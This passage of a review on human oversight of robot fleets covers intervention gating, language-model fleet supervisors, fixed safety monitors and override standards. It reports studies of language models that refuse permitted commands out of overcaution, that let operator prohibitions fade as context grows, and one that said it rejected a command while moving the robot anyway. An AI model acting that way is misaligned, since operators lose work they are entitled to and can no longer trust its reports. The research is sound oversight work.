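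Hoque and colleagues also assume that every operator is equally skilled, always knows what is going on, and can switch robots instantly. The last two assumptions affect the queue. If a warehouse operator needs ten seconds to work out what she is looking at, each request takes 55 seconds, and the two operators can answer 131 an hour. The ordinary 120 requests then take up 92% of their time, up from 75%.

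### Who decides that a robot needs help

In human-gated intervention, a person watches the robot and decides when to take control and when to give it back. In robot-gated intervention, the robot or an algorithm decides when to call for a human. Hoque and colleagues cite HG-DAgger, from 2019, as an example of human gating. Their own group's ThriftyDAgger, from 2021, is robot-gated and calls a human based on how uncertain the robot is and how likely it is to fail at its task. Human gating is a form of operator allocation. Under robot gating, the machine's side decides when to transfer control, but the machine hands control over rather than having it taken by force.

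Human gating requires somebody to watch the robots, and people can't watch many robots closely for long. It also depends on the operator's expertise. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in early, while intermediate and expert operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. Experts then steered it clear, whereas the others often caused unnecessary detours. If the robots would have solved some of the problems that prompted novices to step in early, a fleet would make more work for novices than for experts.

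Robot gating removes the need to watch the robots, but it depends on a good signal of when they need help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) finds, in a driving simulator, that robots' uncertainty doesn't match well with the moments when a human would step in. A fixed uncertainty threshold also becomes outdated as the robot improves. The paper proposes training the gate to imitate human interventions, which applies the idea behind *Scaled Autonomy* to the question of when to help.

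Some recent systems use both kinds of gate. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system in which two people look after 12 real robots. A floor operator walks among the robots, resets their workspaces, and presses a key on a portable keyboard when one needs a takeover. A prediction model can also trigger a takeover. In either case, the robot drops its planned actions and the second person, the teleoperator, steers it through a virtual-reality headset. Learning to steer well takes weeks or months, so the designers want the teleoperator to do nothing else, which gives the person best at controlling the robots little say in when to take over.

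The prediction model learns from the floor operator's key presses. Camera images from the moment of a key press serve as examples of needing help, and images from normal running as examples of not needing it. This resembles the simpler method that did badly in Swamy's simulation, and could have the same flaw. If one robot struggles while the floor operator is busy resetting another, the struggling robot's images may be counted as normal running.

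After training, the robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts at four tasks and worked 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as before. These figures measure the whole training method, so they don't show whether the floor operator or the model is the better judge of when to intervene.

When there are several operators, someone or something also has to choose which one helps. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) proposes an algorithm that matches each failure to an operator based on the skills it requires, the operators' past performance and their workload. Workload alone isn't enough, because a remote operator who is free still can't pick a cable up off the floor.

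### When the program's advice is unreliable

All these methods work only as well as the program's judgement, and the US Army Research Laboratory tested what happens when that judgement is poor. Its program RoboLeader acts as an intermediary between one operator and a team of simulated ground robots. When a road is blocked or a similar event occurs, it finds the robots whose routes are affected (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010, *RoboLeader*). It then plans a detour that keeps as much of the old route as possible and shows it to the operator, who accepts or changes it. This is a form of operator approval in which the program picks the robot.

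Thirty people searched for insurgents and bombs in video from the robots, some with RoboLeader and some without. Each did one mission with four robots and one with eight. RoboLeader's advice was always right, and it cut the average mission from 23.8 to 20.7 minutes, not counting time spent changing routes. But it didn't significantly increase the number of targets people found or reduce their workload. People found about 76% of the targets with four robots and only 62% with eight, whether or not they had RoboLeader. The program took over the route planning, but operators were still limited by having to look at every robot's video.

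Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013) reports a second experiment, in which 40 people each managed four robots with an unreliable RoboLeader. It proposed unnecessary route changes to half the participants and failed to react to some real events for the rest. The researchers set its reliability at either 60% or 90% and told participants which kind of error to expect.

| Average result | Unneeded proposals | Missed events |
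|---|---|---|
| Routes handled correctly | 97% | 71% |
| Targets found | 83% | 59% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 20% | 35% |

Missed events did more damage than unneeded proposals. Participants could check a proposal by glancing at the map, where every real event had an icon. To catch missed events, they had to keep scanning the map. This gave them a better grasp of the mission as a whole, but they overlooked more targets in the video. The number of routes they had to plan by hand seems to have mattered less. Participants whose program was 60% reliable had to plan eight routes, and those whose program was 90% reliable only two, but both groups found similar numbers of targets.

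The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the missions with missed events had ten real events and the others had five. There was no group without RoboLeader, so we can't tell from the experiment whether bad advice was worse than none. The researchers cite an earlier review by Wickens and Dixon that puts the break-even point at about 70% reliability.

For the warehouse, the result suggests setting a low threshold for requests if an operator can dismiss a false one quickly. On a normal day, the two operators have 30 spare minutes an hour between them. That is enough time to handle 360 false requests if each takes five seconds to dismiss, but only 40 if each takes as long as a real one.

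### Whether the ranking is the real authority

In Scaled Autonomy, Fleet-DAgger and HELP, an algorithm can pick the machine while a human does the steering. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe RoboLeader as an intermediate supervisor and argue that layers of such programs can reduce a problem to a manageable size without taking decision authority from the human at the top. A critic could reply that reducing the problem is itself the decision, because if a program selects which robots the operator sees, she has authority only over those robots.

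The overloaded warehouse example supports the critic's view. Suppose the program always puts the 20 robots that carry express orders ahead of the 20 that carry returns. At nine requests each, the express robots can make up to 180 requests an hour, more than the operators can answer, so the returns robots get very little help and nearly all of them stand still. About 18 robots run under any ranking, but the ranking determines which ones. This can happen without anyone overriding anything, and the operators may never notice because they are always busy with a genuine request.

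In its initial period, the C.U.R. ranking leaves fallen robots on the ground because its designers valued training data more than immediate output. That may be a sensible policy, but the operator has no part in choosing it. Any ranking builds in choices like this, whether it comes from a simple score or from a language model that plans for the whole fleet.

On a quiet day, though, the ranking hardly matters, since every robot gets help within a minute or so whatever its place in the queue. The critic is right about which robots get help during an overload, but the argument doesn't hold for what the operator does with them. Once she has a robot, she decides what it does, and she can refuse to drive it past an obstacle however urgent the program's rating.

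*Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared a queue that showed operators one alarm at a time, shortest job first, with an open list that let them choose from all current alarms. Performance was equivalent, so taking the choice away had no measurable benefit or harm.

Crandall and colleagues are more cautious, concluding that a program's calculations should guide an operator's attention, not dictate it. Small changes in the surroundings can make the program's model wrong, and the operator may notice what the model leaves out. The users in Swamy's pilot preferred to have the choice made for them, but their robots all ran through copies of the same three rooms, where a learned score is unlikely to go out of date. A warehouse with a new layout every month is closer to the conditions Crandall and colleagues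 worry about.

Letting operators choose which robot to help also takes time. If each operator spends 15 seconds reading the list before each 45-second request, the two operators can answer 120 requests an hour, a quarter fewer than before. This delay is most harmful in an overload, which is also when the ranking most affects which robots get help. A less time-consuming safeguard is for managers to set priorities in advance and for operators to depart from them only when they see a reason.

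That safeguard doesn't help a robot that never enters the queue. Someone can inspect a ranking, but when a robot-gated system wrongly gives a robot a priority of zero, the operator receives no request that would alert her to the mistake. She can catch it only by watching the robots herself, which is what made RoboLeader's users miss so many targets. HELP addresses the problem by keeping a person on the floor who can press a key to call for a takeover of any robot, but this job occupies one of its two operators.

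## Tests of language models that direct robots

RoboLeader and the program in *Scaled Autonomy* were each built for one kind of fleet. A large language model can do similar work with less engineering, because developers can describe the robots and the goal in ordinary words.

### What the model reads and does

In each planning cycle, a control program sends the model a long text, called its context, which contains standing instructions, the current state of every robot, a record of earlier steps and any messages from the operators. The model answers with function calls, which might assign robot 12 to a packing station or stop robot 17. The control program carries out the calls and adds the results to the next cycle's context. Many systems pass the calls through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between language models and other software.

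A language model's interventions are harder to predict than those of a supervisor that follows fixed rules. The switcher in Chiou's robot trials followed three rules, so anyone who knew the robot's speed could work out when it would act. A language model's decision depends on the whole context, so nobody can list in advance the conditions under which it will stop a robot. However, it can respond to situations that no rule covers, such as a request to keep the robots away from visiting schoolchildren.

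When a language model directs robots, an operator's order becomes text in the model's context, alongside the data about the warehouse. Suppose a description of the warehouse's state takes up 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) per cycle, and an operator types a 20-token order to keep robots out of aisle 7. After 50 cycles, the order is about one part in 5,000 of the context, and nothing marks it as more important than the rest.

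### How orders lose force

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether 12 models kept following three requirements and five prohibitions, all about formatting, during a scripted software-debugging session. When descriptions of extra tools filled up the context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it still included a required incident number every time. Three of the four models with detailed records showed this pattern, while Gemma 4 31B hardly ever broke a rule.

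If the same happens with safety rules, a warehouse model could keep logging every stop in the required format after it starts sending robots into the closed aisle, and the log would look normal. Gamage didn't test this, and a model may well treat a ban on entering an aisle as more important than a ban on bullet points.

Developers often shorten a long context by replacing the older text with a summary, which can remove an order. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave software agents ordinary office and computing tasks, such as sorting a mailbox without deleting anything. The agents took a forbidden action in 87% of runs when the summary left out the operator's limits and such an action was available, but in none when the summary kept the limits. Agents can be expected to break limits they can't see, and because the researchers removed the limits on purpose, 87% is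 not the failure rate of ordinary summaries. But a summary can describe the task well and still omit what the operator prohibited.

Cutting agents' context can also make them worse at their tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that as tasks got longer, success fell faster for agents whose context had been compressed.

### Orders the planner can't edit

Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Authority Injection*, keep operators' orders outside the conversation. The operator submits each order in a fixed format, and a server rejects it if, for example, the robot's number is missing. A program then prints all current orders at the top of every text the model receives. There are three types:

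| Type | Example | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Robot 2's battery is critical, so give it no more jobs | When the operator lifts it or the job concerned is finished |
| Priority | Job 6 is a cardiac arrest, so treat it as most urgent | When the job, or every job of that kind, is finished |
| Strategy | Keep the robots in separate areas | After a set number of planning cycles, or when the mission ends |

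Constraints take precedence over priorities, and priorities over strategies. A new order replaces an older one of the same type about the same robot or job. The model must never break a hard constraint but may break a soft one if no other assignment works.

The server accepts orders only from the operators' interface, which attaches a credential to each one. The model can read the list of orders but cannot add, change or delete entries. If a misleading message in a sensor report caused the model to treat aisle 7 as open again, the order to avoid it would still be on the list in the next cycle.

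The orders are permanent and protected from editing, but they are not a binding override, because the model could still disobey them. They reach the model as text, and the published procedure passes on the model's function calls without checking them against the list.

Tran and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, on eight simulated tasks with two to six robots. Each model did every task five times with a relevant order and five times without. Averaging their scores across the models gives these results:

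| Task and type of order | Jobs completed without order | With order | Models that did better | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent job far away (priority) | 92% | 94% | 1 | 0 |
| Robots bunched on one side (strategy) | 89% | 94% | 1 | 1 |
| Both problems at once (priority and strategy) | 91% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Urgent job appears late (priority) | 83% | 78% | 6 | 2 |
| Job in a sealed room (constraint) | 42% | 72% | 4 | 0 |
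| Jobs that need particular robots (constraint) | 92% | 92% | 1 | 3 |
| Corridor one robot wide (strategy) | 79% | 66% | 2 | 4 |
| Cargo that needs several robots (strategy) | 78% | 78% | 2 | 3 |

Orders helped in 18 of the 71 usable comparisons, hurt in 13 and made no difference in 40. The average rose from 81% to 85%, but nearly all of that gain came from the sealed-room task. Without it, the average was 86% in both conditions. The order in that task was not to assign a job that no robot could reach. This result is a good reason to let operators add facts that a model lacks or has overlooked, but it provides little evidence about the format of the order.

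Some scores fell sharply when the model was given an order. ASI1 fell from 80% to zero on the late urgent job and from 100% to zero on the cargo task, and GPT-4o fell from 100% to 57% in the corridor. DeepSeek-R1 used up its output allowance in the corridor task before assigning any robots, so Tran and colleagues excluded that result. They suggest that an order can interfere with planning that already works. Another possible explanation is that obeying the order itself lowered the score, because a limit on how many robots may use the corridor makes the others wait, and the score counts finished jobs, not obedience.

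The paper also reports that orders cut the amount of text the strongest models processed by up to 38%. The 38% cut was for GPT-4o in the corridor, where it also completed far fewer jobs.

Because the comparison condition had no operator input, the experiment can't show whether a typed order works better than the same sentence in a chat message, or whether it stays effective for longer, which was the reason for inventing the format.

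### Too much caution and too little

Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested how well models keep to safety rules over a long session. The three work at Fraunhofer IPA, a German institute for manufacturing research. In their benchmark, an operator gives commands to a model that controls a humanoid robot, and the model has to apply five rules:

- if the camera is disconnected, stop;
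- if a person is within 1 metre, move at no more than 30% of full speed;
- if a person is within half a metre, stop;
- if the battery is below 15%, sit down and refuse to move;
- never leave the marked workspace.

They grade each response on a four-point scale. Suppose a person is 0.85 metres away and the operator asks for 60% speed. Correct compliance is to move at 30%. Overcompliance is to refuse to move. Undercompliance is to slow down too little, for example to 45%, and a full violation is to move at 60%. A conventional safety program, which follows the rule exactly, would always comply correctly.

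Four models each completed ten sessions of 100 commands, with sensor readings supplied as text. In half the sessions, the model received the full history each time, and in the other half it received the last 20 messages and a summary of the rest. The safety rules were in its standing instructions throughout, so shortening the history didn't remove them. Violations in the table include undercompliance, and procedural errors are mainly needless refusals and skipped sensor checks.

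| Model | Violations in 500 commands, full history | Shortened history | Procedural errors per session, full history | Shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 40.6 | 22.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 | 78.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 156 | 51 | near 100 | near 100 |

Shortening the history removed old arguments and outdated readings, so the three larger models almost stopped refusing commands without checking anything. With the full history, GPT-4o-mini sometimes refused up to eight more commands after the camera was working again, because the context still contained the earlier disconnection.

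Yet GPT-4o-mini's violations nearly doubled. Bajrami and colleagues think shortening the history removed the early exchanges in which the model got into the routine of checking every sensor. The evidence for this increase is weak. With the full history, three of GPT-4o-mini's five sessions had no violations and one had 13, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the test in a physics simulation, GPT-4o-mini's violations fell slightly, from 34 to 29. Procedural errors again fell for all three models.

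Counting violations isn't enough, because a model can also fail by being too cautious. Each session had 17 occasions when the right response was to slow down to 30%. With the full history, Gemini did this less than twice per session on average and mostly refused to move. A larger Qwen model had no violations in the simulation, but it refused 62% of commands outright. This overcompliance resembles a false takeover because the supervisor blocks something it should have allowed, and operators who face it all day have a reason to look for ways around the supervisor.

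A model can also misreport its own actions. In one case, the operator asked for 50% speed while a person was 0.6 metres away. GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected the command but moved the robot at 50% anyway. An operator reading the replies without watching the robot would have missed the violation.

Response times are also a problem. The warehouse supervisor that detects a drifting robot after half a second has about three seconds left to stop it. The three cloud models typically took 3.7 to 5.9 seconds to handle a command. Only the small Qwen model, which ran on a local computer, was fast enough, at under two seconds, but it committed the most violations.

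### Do stronger models keep to the rules?

The models in both tests are older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, so these scores don't show what the strongest can do. *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on one of the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model controlled a single simulated robot arm that had to move objects without touching an obstacle. When it was told not to touch the obstacle and given a library of stored skills, it left the obstacle undisturbed in only 34% of runs, compared with 44% for the older GPT-5.5. The agent's written reasoning mentioned the obstacle, but its plan often went straight through it.

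The researchers then added code outside the model that rejected any route too close to the obstacle, along with a procedure for choosing a safe grip. With these additions, GPT-6 Astra avoided the obstacle in 92% of runs, and its success rate at the task rose from 50% to 81%. The additions helped the model plan as well as blocking its mistakes, so the gain isn't due to enforcement alone. The standard was also strict, since moving the obstacle by more than a millimetre counted as a collision. Still, a written rule alone was not enough, even with a much stronger model.

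### A model that hands robots to other programs

A supervisor can leave some robots to another system. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation*, Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026) simulated a city in which fire spreads and people need an escort to safety. A language model decides which drones to hand to a separate coordination protocol, which keeps them moving around the map without further instructions. The model sets jobs for the remaining robots, and an optimisation program decides which ground robot does each job.

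This system rescued 98% of people, compared with 89% for the better of two earlier designs that the researchers rebuilt for the test. When the model also had to plan the drones' routes, it rescued 93%, but those people reached safety sooner. The researchers ran each version only five times, so the five-point difference is uncertain.

The system also gives the model a fresh summary of the map and the robots each time, instead of the full history. With the full history, it rescued only 83%. The summary works because the current state of the city contains nearly everything the model needs. It does not contain an operator's orders, so the summary would have to include them separately. Mendoza and colleagues leave human input during the mission to future work, so in their tests the model and the programs around it have all the authority over allocation.

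### Where the operator fits in

*OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes that a person should deal with one orchestrating agent, which splits a request into goals and distributes them to other agents. In its example of a trip to San Francisco, if the flight clashes with an evening show, the system flags the conflict, suggests repairs and pauses only the affected work until the user chooses. The system therefore requires operator approval only for conflicts. As with robot-gated intervention, the person never hears about a problem that the program misses. Zhou describes a design for software agents and has not yet tested it with users.

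In April 2026, Qin, Luan and colleagues proposed *Federated Single-Agent Robotics*, which divides human oversight between two levels. A local operator oversees one robot, and a fleet operator steps in when a problem involves several. Each robot keeps its own rules and can refuse requests from other robots. A request may have no power to override the receiving robot's schedule, or it may carry a soft priority, a right to interrupt, or a right that applies only in emergencies. When something fails, the robot first tries to recover by itself, then asks another robot for help, then the fleet program, and finally a person.

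In simulation, this arrangement completed 93% of tasks, about the same as a central controller (94%). It called on the fleet operator in 14% of runs, compared with 32% for the central controller. Qin and colleagues built the central controller themselves and acknowledge that this may favour their own design. The central controller sent every failure straight to the centre, so its higher rate of human intervention is unsurprising.

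Involving a person only as the last step makes sense when a gripper slips, but not when someone is standing in the robot's path. Withdrawal of a robot's authority takes effect only at its next request and doesn't interrupt what it is already doing, so an emergency stop would need a separate route.

### Monitors, models and operators

Together, these works suggest that fixed monitors should enforce hard limits, language models should judge situations that are hard to reduce to rules, and operators should issue binding orders. Bajrami and colleagues recommend these roles for monitors and language models. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise leaves fast physical hazards to automatic protection, and it gives people decisions that involve authorisation or ambiguity when there is enough time.

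The case for fixed monitors, which industrial machines have long used, is the strongest. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, separated what a model is told from what the system enforces. Their model planned for a drone and a rover, and for a humanoid and a four-legged robot. Even when the model had a list of the robots' abilities, and in some conditions the workflow rules too, 23% to 29% of the steps sent to the robots were faulty. A fixed program that checked every step before passing it on cut this to zero. In one test, the researchers ran identical plans with and without the check, and the faulty steps fell from 9 in 35 to none, so better planning can't explain the result.

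The researchers chose faults that the program could detect, which makes the result of zero less impressive. A monitor enforces only the limits that someone has written down, using only the sensors it has. In the Fraunhofer tests, 3 of the 61 violations by the cloud models happened because the sensor put the person farther away than they were. A fixed monitor using the same reading would have made the same mistake.

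There is much less evidence that models are good at judging context. Bajrami and colleagues give "do not hand the tool blade-first" as an example of a rule that is hard to program, but they haven't tested any such rule yet. They argue that a model that can't follow a numerical limit can't be trusted with a vaguer one. That is a sensible precaution, though the two abilities may be separate, and a model that is careless about a speed limit could still reliably hand over a knife safely.

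More information can also make a model's errors harder to spot. When someone asked Liu's system to take a cube to a rooftop helipad that wasn't among its locations, a model with little information invented a function, an error any program would reject. A model with the full list of locations silently substituted a real location for the helipad. The check caught this only because it included a rule against replacing what the user had asked for.

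To be binding, operators' orders need enforcement too. The program that screens the model's function calls could easily enforce an order to give robot 2 no more jobs by rejecting any new job for that robot. Tran's order format and Liu's check would work well together for this, but neither paper tests the combination. An order to keep the robots spread out is harder to enforce, because someone must first define how far apart is enough.

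A monitor can't correct overcompliance, however, because it can stop a robot but can't make a model move one that the model wrongly keeps still. If every command has to go through the model, as in the Fraunhofer benchmark, the model can block the operator even if the design gives the operator final authority. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) includes a mode in which a person takes direct control of the robot. For that to work when the model is at fault, the operator's controls have to bypass the model, though they can still pass through the monitor that enforces the hard limits.

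## Override arrangements in aircraft, factories and warehouses

Aircraft and process plants relied on fixed monitors long before anyone proposed them for language models. Their designs differ a good deal in what triggers the override, who chose the trigger, which machine it affects and who can take back control.

### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with Lockheed Martin and NASA to prevent them. Its software keeps calculating the path an automatic recovery would follow and compares it with a stored terrain map. When that path gets too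 close to the ground, the software takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

The designers set the system to take over very late. One requirement Air Combat Command lists is that it activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in the system's first save, it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. A pilot who is aware of the ground will normally have pulled up by then, so a late trigger causes few false takeovers.

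A warning has to come earlier than an automatic takeover, because the pilot needs time to respond. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second. Pulling up at 5 g, it loses about 210 metres of height before it levels out. If the pilot takes two seconds to respond, the aircraft loses another 250 metres. The warning therefore has to sound at more than twice the height needed for the pull-up alone, and pilots who fly low on purpose would hear it often.

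Airliners have only warnings of this kind. Inagaki points out that neither the ground proximity warning nor the traffic collision system he describes can manoeuvre the aircraft. When the traffic system tells pilots to climb, for example, they are supposed to start within five seconds, but they may ignore advice they are sure is wrong. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a ground warning immediately but forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism to retract them could have prevented the crash. The mechanism would have overridden the pilots only on the speed brakes.

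Auto GCAS is a reclaimable override. Defence Blog notes that it needs no action from the pilot but has a pilot override function. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who passed out under high g-forces in an F-16, so he couldn't use that function, and survived because the system flew the recovery. The right to cancel is riskier when a pilot is awake but disoriented, because he may cancel a correct recovery.

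Official counts of the aircraft and pilots saved differ. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. An earlier count, in the laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, so the totals probably differ mainly because they date from different times.

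These saves are some of the best evidence from real use that a machine should decide when to take over, because in each case the alternative was almost certainly a crash. But a count of saves leaves out false takeovers, recoveries that pilots cancelled and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flight into the ground. Combined with Weber's 75%, that would be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. However, the 98% is the share the system should be able to prevent, and the counts of saves can't confirm it.

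The choice of machine is trivial here, because there is only one aircraft to pull up. The choice matters in the combined system that Weber describes, which also prevents midair collisions. When two aircraft are on a collision course, something has to determine which of them turns and in which direction.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Auto GCAS doesn't judge whether the pilot is flying well. It checks only whether a recovery is still possible. Engineers apply the same idea to software that is too complicated to verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha described the approach, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), and aviation engineers often call it run-time assurance. It has three parts:

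- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody can prove safe;
- a safe controller, which is simple enough to verify and may do no more than brake;
- a monitor, which switches from the first to the second.

Engineers first work out the set of states from which the safe controller can still prevent an accident. At each check, the monitor calculates whether the machine could leave that set before the next check. If it could, the monitor switches to the safe controller. The complex controller can be anything, including a neural network or a language model, because safety depends only on the simple monitor and safe controller, and on the sensors and brakes they use.

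For a warehouse robot heading towards a person, the safe controller is the brake, and the monitor must act when the distance between them falls to

*v*² / 2*a* + *v*τ + *w*(τ + *v*/*a*).

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *a* is how hard it brakes, τ is the longest delay before the brakes act, and *w* is how fast the person is walking towards it. The drifting robot in the earlier example travels at 1.5 metres per second and needs half a metre to stop once the brakes act. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the monitor has to act when the robot is 0.8 metres from a person who is standing still, or 2.1 metres from one who is walking towards it at the same speed.

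The supervisor in that example stopped the robot nearly five metres away. A Simplex monitor would have given the robot about two more seconds to correct itself, and might never have had to intervene. But waiting that long leaves no room for error. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes half as hard as the engineers assumed, a monitor that acts at 0.8 metres will not stop it in time.

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it did so as soon as the robot was barely safe again, control could keep passing back and forth between the two controllers, much as it did between the operator and the switcher in Chiou's trials. A common remedy is to require a wider safety margin for returning control than for taking it.

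Simplex also requires a safe state to switch to, and finding one is harder for some machines than for others. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A robot can safely stop almost anywhere, but not in front of a fire exit during an evacuation, and a monitor that checks one robot at a time won't detect the exit.

### Shutdown systems in process plants

In a chemical plant, an ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures near their targets. A separate safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves, shuts down part of the plant if a reading crosses a limit. A typical rule would close a reactor's feed valve when the pressure exceeds 12 bar. Engineers choose the limits after studying what could go wrong. The rule also names the equipment to shut down, so nobody has to choose it during an emergency.

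Plants often use several sensors and let them vote. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous pressure and, when the pressure is normal, a 1% chance of reporting a dangerous one. If the sensors fail independently, the voting rule has these effects:

| Shut down if | Dangers missed | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reports danger | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors does | 0.01% | 1.99% |
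| Both of two sensors do | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With one or two sensors, engineers have to trade missed takeovers against false ones. A third sensor allows a majority vote, which makes both errors less likely than with a single sensor. If each sensor is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But sensors from the same maker can share a fault, and if a tenth of failures affect all three at once, the figure rises to about 0.12%. The Boeing 737 MAX's software used no such vote and pushed the nose down based on a single sensor.

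Operators can usually trigger a shutdown by hand, but they can't cancel one that has begun. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, the plant normally stays in its safe state until someone resets it.

Technicians sometimes need to bypass a shutdown function, for instance to test a sensor while the plant is running. Under the standard, a lock or password should protect the bypass, and other precautions, such as a person watching the gauge, should cover the danger during the bypass. Permission to bypass is therefore separate from permission to run the plant, and people use it before an emergency rather than during one.

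That separation depends on how well people manage the keys. In 2017 attackers broke into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them. A physical key switch on the controllers could have prevented this, but someone had left it in the position that allows programming. The plant shut down when the attackers' code caused a fault.

### AI control of cooling and chemical plants

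More recently, AI has taken over some of the ordinary control that these safety systems guard. In 2016 Google began using a program from its AI laboratory DeepMind to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres. The recommendations required operator approval, and operators found that vetting them and carrying them out took too much effort. By 2018 the program was controlling the cooling directly. Google and DeepMind described the change in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018).

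Every five minutes, the program reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and picks the best combination that satisfies the safety constraints the data-centre operators wrote. The program discards low-confidence actions, and a local control system checks the rest against its own limits before carrying them out. If the AI fails or an operator ends AI control, the local system returns to its conventional rules.

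In this design, the AI is the subordinate machine. It controls pumps and fans, but the local system can reject its commands. Operators don't have to approve each setting, and they can remove the AI from control. This works because the conventional rules can run the cooling without it. If only the AI could run the plant, the right to remove it would be of little use.

Google reported that energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% in the first months of direct control. It attributed the growth to the program learning from more data, so the figures don't show how much removing the approval step contributed. They also don't show how often operators exited AI control, or whether they were right to do so.

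*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial buildings. In the same year, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI control a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Experienced staff had previously worked the column's valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't control it. Both projects show that AI can run such equipment for weeks at a time, but neither tested who should decide when the AI stops.

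### Who has the warehouse robot

A warehouse may use robots from several manufacturers under one fleet program. The German car industry's association (VDA) and the country's machinery makers developed VDA 5050, a common interface between the robots and the program. Version 3.0 is the first to account for robots that plan their own paths, according to VDA (2026).

Each robot reports an operating mode, which shows whether the fleet program has control. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) defines seven modes, of which these four matter most here:

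| Mode | Who controls the robot | What happens to its current order |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The fleet program | The robot carries it out |
| Semi-automatic | The fleet program, but a local control panel sets the speed | The robot carries it out |
| Intervened | Not the fleet program; a person can drive from the panel | The robot keeps it and resumes afterwards |
| Manual | Not the fleet program; a person can drive from the panel | The robot deletes it |

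Suppose a worker steers a robot round a fallen box. While the robot is in intervened mode, the fleet program may send it new orders for later, but it can't take back control, and the only immediate command it may give is to cancel the current order. When the worker switches the robot back to automatic, the robot carries on with its old job. This arrangement prevents conflicts for control in which each party keeps reversing the other. It also reduces the risk of a control deficit, because the robot reports to the fleet program that somebody else is in charge.

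The reports can be late, however. A robot may not report manual mode while any action in its order is unfinished, and it can't cancel some actions once they have started. If a worker takes over while the robot is lowering a shelf, for example, the fleet program may not receive the report until the shelf is down.

A robot must sometimes request permission from the fleet program, for example to enter a restricted zone or leave its set path to get around an obstacle. The program can grant, queue or reject the request, or later revoke the permission. If no answer comes, the robot must treat the request as rejected. Permission may also expire, in which case the robot follows a preset fallback, such as stopping. Waiting is normally the safe choice when a robot needs permission to enter shared space, but not when an emergency stop needs an operator's approval.

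A supervisor shouldn't rely on this interface for emergency stops, because it sends immediate commands on a "best effort" basis, with no guarantee that they arrive. A robot that loses its connection keeps going to the last point the fleet software had cleared. VDA states that the interface document is not a safety standard. The document also doesn't allocate responsibilities between operators, manufacturers and fleet software, so the interface can be used to establish who controlled a robot at a given moment but not whether they should have.

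### One party may start a machine, anyone may stop it

Safety rules settle part of that question. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, contains a rule called single point of control. In the 2011 edition, which ISO has since revised, while a technician has a robot under local control from a teach pendant (a handheld panel), no other source may start it moving or take it out of local control. The rule protects the technician, who may have an arm inside the machine.

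The European Union's Machinery Regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex 2026) applies the same principle to machinery in general. If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for stop controls. Stopping takes priority over starting, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received the command.

Under these rules, only one party at a time may make the machine move, but several may stop it. A supervisory AI that can only halt robots, even if it can halt any of them, is compatible with this. One that can also restart robots or drive them out of the way has to be locked out whenever a technician has local control.

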